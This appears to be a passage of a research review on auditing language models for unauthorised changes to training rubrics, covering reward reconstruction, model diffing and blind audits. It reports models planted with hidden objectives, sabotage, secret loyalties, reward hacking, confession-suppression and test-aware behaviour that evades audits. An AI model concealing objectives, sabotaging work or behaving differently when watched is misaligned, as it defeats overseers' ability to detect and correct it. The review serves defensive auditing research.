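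An investigator looking for an unauthorised edit cares which of the rewards is the true one, though someone who wants to train a similar model may not. A judge might give each training answer the same score whether the criterion favours directness or penalises length, even when only one of those criteria was in the approved rubric. Training would then produce the same model either way, and no test of that model could show which criterion the judge had received.

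### Finding principles in stored labels

If a DPO pipeline's file of chosen and rejected answers survives, it is a better place to look for the criteria than the model, because it records the verdicts directly. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a way to compress such a file into a short list of written principles:

1. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
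2. Software groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, to see how often it leads to the original verdict.
5. The software keeps the principles that help most.

The researchers first tried this on sets of 30 comparisons that followed three known rules. In one set, the rules were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles often closely matched the rules.

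In a harder test, the researchers reversed every label in a set of human preferences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels when it used its own judgment. When given principles extracted from 65 comparisons, it agreed with 66% of the labels on comparisons it had not seen. In a test with 324 comparisons, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles did not improve agreement with the original labels, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them.

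A rubric edit would normally be far subtler than reversing every label, so investigators could not rely on the agreement rate to reveal it. They would have to read the principles and compare them with the approved rubric. Findeis and colleagues caution that the list of principles loses information and that other lists could also explain the labels. By default, the method drops any principle relevant to less than 10% of comparisons. A bias towards one company would probably fall below that threshold unless investigators analysed questions about companies separately.

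*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for the features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complex data into a limited number of features, to find 32 features per dataset, such as using emojis or refusing a request. A language model describes each feature in words. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature affects an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

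Across seven datasets, these features predicted the labels with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766, so the readable features captured about two-thirds of what it had learned. In votes from the public website LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In another dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered the chance of winning by 34 points. Few people would have thought to test for that preference, so the method could also help find biases that nobody suspects.

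Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those it expresses. Labels can reveal a preference for a company only if, in some pairs of answers, one answer favours the company and the other does not. The researchers also stress that their features correlate with the choices and may not have caused them. A model can learn a feature that is only correlated with the choices, so this caveat matters less for predicting the model's behaviour than for working out what a rubric contained.

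### Reconstructing the reward from a model's answers

If the labels are gone, investigators can ask the earlier and later models the same questions and look for a reward that would explain the differences. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this method on two small models that they had trained to produce less toxic text. They taught a scoring layer to rate non-toxic outputs above toxic ones. Because they chose the examples by toxicity, the experiment shows that the method can reconstruct a reward when investigators already know what it concerns, but not that it can discover what an unknown reward concerns. The method also depended on the original training having worked. When that training had gone badly, the reward reconstructed from the smaller model was no better than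 chance.

Their results also show that the ambiguity Skalse and colleagues described occurs in practice. The researchers saved 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model. Eight classified text about equally well, but some of these mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a range of plausible rewards. A wide range means that the evidence fits many explanations. The researchers added evidence in five rounds, and the range narrowed each time. A model trained on the first round's estimate avoided toxic words by producing broken, repetitive text. Training on estimates from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. However, the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of text features, which may be too simple for a long rubric.

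In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no labels for good and bad answers. For each question, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the earlier model. They train a network to give the trained model's answer the highest score, and use its scores as the reconstructed reward. They tested the method with five reward models, so they could compare each reconstruction with the reward used in training.

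| Study | Size of trained model | Original reward | Accuracy of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 million and 410 million parameters | Low toxicity | Classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly |
| Bou and colleagues | 1 billion and 8 billion parameters | Helpfulness | Picked out the trained model's answer in about 73% of pairs |
| Beigi and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Five reward models | Agreed with the original reward on 84% to 88% of pairs |

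The studies measure different things, so the table does not show which method is best. Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on their reconstructed rewards. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, these models beat the models trained on the original rewards 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good.

Even so, this accuracy is too low to reveal a small edit. The reconstructed rewards disagreed with the true ones on 12% to 16% of pairs without any tampering. Suppose the usual rate is 14% and an edit reverses 2% of the judge's verdicts. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, the reconstruction will disagree with the approved rubric on about 15.4% of pairs, which is within the normal range. An edit that reversed 28% of verdicts, like the most damaging one in Ding and colleagues' study, would raise disagreement to about 34%. Testing sensitive subjects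 separately would make smaller edits easier to find.

These experiments also had favourable conditions, because each model had learned from a single known reward. Beigi and colleagues also needed a lot of data. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards was 0.89 with 50,000 pairs of answers and 0.79 with 5,000. They needed another 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour to identify which features of a reward were harmful, and investigators would not have such examples for a bias they did not yet suspect.

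### Comparing checkpoints

Investigators can also look for differences between two checkpoints, a method called model diffing, without trying to reconstruct a reward. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that model diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the simplest methods. The method runs the earlier and later models on the same ordinary text, such as the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each position, it lists the 100 possible next tokens whose scores rose most between the earlier model and the later one. Tokens that appear on many lists are clues to what the later model learned, even when the text is about something unrelated.

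The researchers tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model that others had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most common tokens included "chocolate", which matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The researchers connected the tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but they already had the list of beliefs. Someone without it would have learned that chocolate had become more prominent, but not what the model believed about it.

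The choice of text also affects which beliefs show up. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, so investigators should include text in every language and on every subject that the suspect rubric covered.

An earlier method, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), compares the models' internal activity on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues found that it worked less well than their own method, both when the training data covered a single topic and when they mixed in ordinary text. The mixed data is the more realistic test for a grading change, because an edited rubric may apply to only a small part of a training run.

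Investigators may not need to examine the model's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that a language model asked to describe behavioural differences between models did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Its descriptions were usually more general, which could make them easier to compare with a rubric.

The reliability of these methods is hard to judge. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), published scores often cannot be compared, because some studies measure whether a method flags individual inputs and others grade its description of a whole model. The tools can also create apparent differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on artificial data in which one supposed difference came partly from how the researchers had set up the tool.

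Comparing models that should not differ helps guard against false discoveries. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) includes such a test and reports none. A developer could train two models with the same approved rubric but different random seeds and measure how much they differ. Only differences clearly larger than these would need an explanation.

### From a changed model to a cause

A real change in behaviour can have many causes besides an edited rubric. The developer may have added new data, updated the judge or changed the weight of another reward. As the Price equation shows, a trait can also spread without any criterion mentioning it, because good answers happen to share it.

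Knowing when a behaviour began helps to narrow down its cause, because investigators can check what else changed at that point, including the prompt, the data and the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using AI agents to find when habits began in models that had learned to exploit their rubrics. The agents looked for a suspicious habit across widely spaced checkpoints, found the stretch of training in which it increased, then examined that stretch more closely. The method succeeded in three cases, mostly involving obvious habits such as stock phrases. Subtler behaviour may need human review or better comparison tools, according to the study.

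Retraining gives much stronger evidence. Investigators can start from the checkpoint before the change and train one model with the approved rubric and another with the suspect one, keeping everything else the same. If they repeat this with several random seeds and only the suspect rubric produces the behaviour, they have shown that the rubric can cause it. Ding and colleagues' experiment had this basic design. But investigators need the text of the suspect rubric, which they cannot recover from the model's behaviour alone.

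Investigators who don't have the grading instructions used in the original run can still retrain the model with the approved rubric. If the behaviour appears again, they do not need an unauthorised edit to explain it. If it does not, something in the original run was different, but it could have been the routing or the reward weights rather than the rubric.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) tests whether a company trains on users' documents by planting signals in them that should produce a recognisable habit in the trained model. Before training, a developer could similarly add a harmless preference to its approved rubric, like the cheese preferences in Khursheed and colleagues' constitution. If the finished model lacked the preference, the approved rubric might not have been used in training. If the model had it, the rubric probably was used, though someone could still have changed another criterion.

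Investigators can't tell from the trained model who edited the grading instructions, because the same text would produce the same model whichever employee submitted it. A bias that benefits a particular person may suggest a motive, but that person may have known nothing about it. To identify the editor, investigators need access logs, approval records or testimony.

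## Auditing a model without knowing what was changed

Investigators who compare a model with its approved rubric already have a suspicion to test, but a developer often has only a finished model and doesn't know whether anyone altered its training. In a blind audit, investigators examine a model without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. Researchers test how well such audits work by planting a behaviour in a model and counting how often investigators identify it.

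### A model that exploited its graders

The closest published test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They first trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit those biases in its answers and to hide that objective.

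Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three identified the objective. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and that the team that could only query the model failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* notes that sparse autoencoders could help recover the objective from the model's internal activity, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

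AI agents have since tried the same task. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO, pairing answers that exploited many biases with answers that exploited few. They left five biases out of this stage, but the model came to exploit those more often too, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. After training against confessions, it almost never revealed this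 aim, even when the automated interrogator had been told what the biases were.

Two indirect techniques had sometimes worked on the original model. Researchers had it write the user's next message, which revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, or continue a third-person passage about "the assistant", which did so in 11.4%. Both techniques failed on the replica, so auditors cannot assume that a method that works on one model will work on a similar one.

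Auditors looking for a grading change would lack two advantages that the auditors in Marks and colleagues' study had. The model in that study had been trained on descriptions of its biases, so it could describe them, and auditors could find those descriptions by searching the training data. A grading prompt goes to the judge model, and the model being trained normally never sees it. The trained model may therefore have a bias that it cannot describe, and a search of its training text would not turn up the edited criterion. But someone who edits only a rubric also has not trained the model to hide the resulting bias, so it may be visible in ordinary answers.

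### What auditing tools find

AuditBench is a collection of 56 models for testing auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with either documents describing it or example conversations showing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

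The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, because a real auditor would also have to follow up the wrong guesses.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a second model to write many varied openings, had the target continue them as plain text, and gave the agent all the results. Without that help, the agent rarely used the same technique well, and in two-thirds of attempts it never tried the technique.

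The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations. A grading change is more like the example conversations, since the model learns from answers and never reads a description of the bias. The lower figure may be too pessimistic for a grading change, because the models in the hardest group also had the stronger of the two kinds of training not to confess.

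Ordinary conversation reliably exposed flattery and self-promotion, because the models showed them in many answers. But it led the agent to the right answer in only one of 16 attempts on one version of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation. That version showed its bias only when a conversation turned to specific legislation.

Routine tests should therefore have a good chance of finding a broad shift caused by a grading change if they measure the right thing. Testers also need to hold long conversations. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 17 of 64 attempts. That rose to 41 when it had transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that develops short instructions into longer test conversations. But the agent relied too heavily on the transcripts, and as a result it identified a bias about animal welfare in 37 attempts instead of 60.

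### Why average scores can miss a problem

A company preparing to release a model may have thousands of test conversations but only a few hours of an expert's time to review them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of Anthropic's audit under these conditions. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher then had two hours to review the results without knowing which models were which.

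The researcher classified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of them. It had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

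A bias that appears on only one subject could get lost in the overall average. If it affects 1% of test conversations and raises their scores by five points on a ten-point scale, the average rises by only 0.05 points. Reviewers should read the conversations with the most extreme scores on each subject as well as comparing averages.

The result is reassuring only about crude misbehaviour, because some saboteurs stated their aim outright in their reasoning and none had learned to hide it. An audit is much more sensitive when the harmless models used for comparison behave well. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

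### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger planted a much narrower behaviour. They fine-tuned open Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme actions, such as sabotage or political violence, only when the user expressed extreme views and the action would benefit one particular politician. They trained the models on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In many of these, one of the two conditions was missing and the model refused, which taught it to limit the behaviour to cases that met both.

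The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, which use only a model's answers:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer for it
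- writing the start of what looked like its private notes
- having it continue plain text outside the chat format
- having it write both sides of a conversation

The researchers ran each technique 30 times on every model at each of five levels of prior knowledge, which gave 150 attempts per technique on each model. They checked every apparent success by hand, and the table shows the share of attempts confirmed to have revealed the loyalty.

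| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Without the politician's name, the auditors had no success in 1,350 attempts on the three models. With the name but not the conditions, their best technique, directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model, succeeded in five of 30 attempts (17%).

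These are rates per attempt, and an auditor can make many attempts. When the auditor knew the name, each model revealed the loyalty at least five times in 150 attempts. Recognising a genuine result is harder, because models often invent secret loyalties when asked leading questions. The researchers used an automated judge to flag possible successes, and about a third of those were false. They could tell because they knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not.

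Petri did no better without the politician's name. It gave the trained and untrained models about the same scores, and the loyalty did not appear in its conversations.

### Screening the training data

Training data gave better evidence than the finished model. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and trained a new 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. The models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the intended cases. Lamerton and Roger also had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning they were as training data, on a scale of 1 to 5.

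| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were planted. It fell because there were fewer planted conversations, while false alarms stayed at two per sample. If the screen caught 40% of planted conversations and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, a planted share of 0.1% would give a precision of about 2%. Reviewers would read around 50 flagged conversations for each planted one they found. That is still manageable for a small dataset, but these rates come from so few conversations that they are only a rough guide.

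A rubric edit adds no planted conversations to the training data for auditors to find. The closest alternative would be to screen the answers that received the highest rewards. That would probably work less well, because Lamerton and Roger's planted conversations encouraged serious crimes, whereas an answer that recommends one company's printers looks harmless. Reviewers would have to compare many such answers to notice that they kept recommending the same company.

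### Why auditors should substitute other names

An auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to a certain politician may get it to endorse something extreme on that politician's behalf, but the model might have done the same for anyone. When Petri was given both the politician's identity and the conditions, the researchers saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three trained models. But they also saw what looked like loyalty in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. An auditor who tested only the trained models would have mistaken a general weakness for evidence of loyalty.

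A matched control repeats the same test with only the name changed. Lamerton and Roger substituted four other politicians in the tests of the 7-billion-parameter model. With the five black-box techniques, the model showed loyalty to the real principal in 18% of 50 attempts and to the others in 4% to 8%. The difference points to the right person, but the samples are small and some margins of error overlap. When Petri had the name but not the activating conditions, substituting other names revealed no clear difference, because the loyalty appeared too rarely.

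The controls also show how closely a loyalty is limited to its intended beneficiary. The researchers trained one model without the conversations in which it should refuse. It supported extreme action for the wrong politician in 19% of cases, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one. Someone who edits a rubric may have no way to add such conversations, so a bias towards one party or company could extend to similar ones. An auditor who tested for bias towards a similar party or company might then still find the bias.

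For a grading change, the best control adds a copy of the model saved before the suspect training. Models often favour famous companies or politicians for innocent reasons, such as how often they appear in pretraining text. Comparing the two copies separates an old preference from a new one:

shift = (name − other names) in the later model − (name − other names) in the earlier model

Suppose the later model favours a company in 58% of comparisons, while similar companies average 50%. If the figures for the earlier model were 56% and 50%, training added only two points of the eight-point gap. The auditor also needs an independent way to decide which answers count as favourable, because the judge used in training might have the same bias.

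### Guessing who benefits

An auditor cannot test for every possible bias, but can list the few people and organisations that would gain much from a biased model. The list might include the developer and its executives, major investors and customers, competitors, governments and political parties. Checking 50 such names is feasible if the bias appears in ordinary answers.

If about half of all answers favour a given name, roughly 1,000 answers per name from each copy of the model would give a 90% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point shift. The risk of a false alarm across the 50 names would be about 5%. The test would take 100,000 answers, which software can collect and score.

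The main objection is that a narrow bias also depends on conditions that activate it. If it appears in only a tenth of the questions, a ten-point shift averages only one point, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many answers. Auditors could instead test each name under each likely condition, but with 50 names, 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that takes 20,000 conversations, not counting controls. Lamerton and Roger consider brute-force search impractical even for a moderately broad list, and suggest starting with the most plausible threats. A developer that knows which subjects a suspect rubric covered can rule out most of the conditions.

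The list may also leave out the real beneficiary. An insider might favour an obscure supplier, or a cause with no single name. An executive who chooses the auditors might prefer not to be on the list, so someone independent should help write it. Some biases may not benefit anyone. The edits in Ding and colleagues' study made models brief or overcautious. A list of names would have missed both effects, though routine tests of helpfulness and refusals should catch them.

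Some AuditBench results suggest that auditors can find a beneficiary without a list of candidates. One of its models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. Another tool had the model write messages from imagined users, many of whom said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the auditing agent to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions were trained on text about or involving Anthropic researchers, so the method might work less well after a grading change, where the judge could reward favouritism only in answers to the existing questions.

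### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in an audit as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this assumption less safe. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often write that they are in an evaluation and speculate about its purpose, and that they occasionally change their behaviour in response.

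A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. It found such evidence in 43% of audit conversations with its new Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

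*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, which took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and the post describes it as very tentative.

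Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. A model's guess about a test's purpose may therefore affect its results more than recognizing that it is being tested.

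How easily an auditor can detect a grading change depends on what the model learned from it. A simple habit, such as OpenAI's goblins, would probably appear in tests as well as in ordinary use, because the model has no reason to suppress it. A model that has learned to infer what its grader rewards might suppress a bias whenever it detects signs of an audit. Substituting names would not reveal that bias, because a model that behaved impartially throughout the test would treat all the names alike.

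Auditors can reduce the problem by asking realistic questions that do not hint at the suspected bias. A request to compare two accounting programs looks like ordinary use, and putting each version of the question in a separate conversation hides the name swap from the model. The developer can also run the same comparison on real conversations, with suitable privacy protections. A bias that appears there but not in tests would be a warning sign.

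### What access to the weights adds

Auditors who have a model's weights can examine its internal activity as well as its answers, which can give them a hint about what was changed that a blind audit lacks. In the AuditBench model that was sceptical about AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and identified the bias in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one in 16 when it could only chat with the model. A tool that describes internal activity in plain language raised the figure to 14, but the best black-box tools reached 15.

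Across AuditBench, internal tools helped much less. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and from 33.5% to 34.4% on the equivalent models trained on example conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Part of the problem was that the agent used the evidence poorly. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the tools showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

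Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar clue in their replication of Marks and colleagues' model. One feature became active when the model added unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote, all of which exploited supposed biases in reward models. A feature shared by such different habits suggests that they have the same cause. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers did not know whether it would have led an audit team to the answer.

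Lamerton and Roger did not test internal methods on their loyal models. They point to earlier work in which simple classifiers trained on internal activity detected *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, but it is unclear whether these classifiers would detect a loyalty with flexible conditions. No one appears to have run a blind audit on a model trained with an edited rubric. Models like those Ding and colleagues trained would suit such a test, because each has a counterpart trained with the original rubric as a control.
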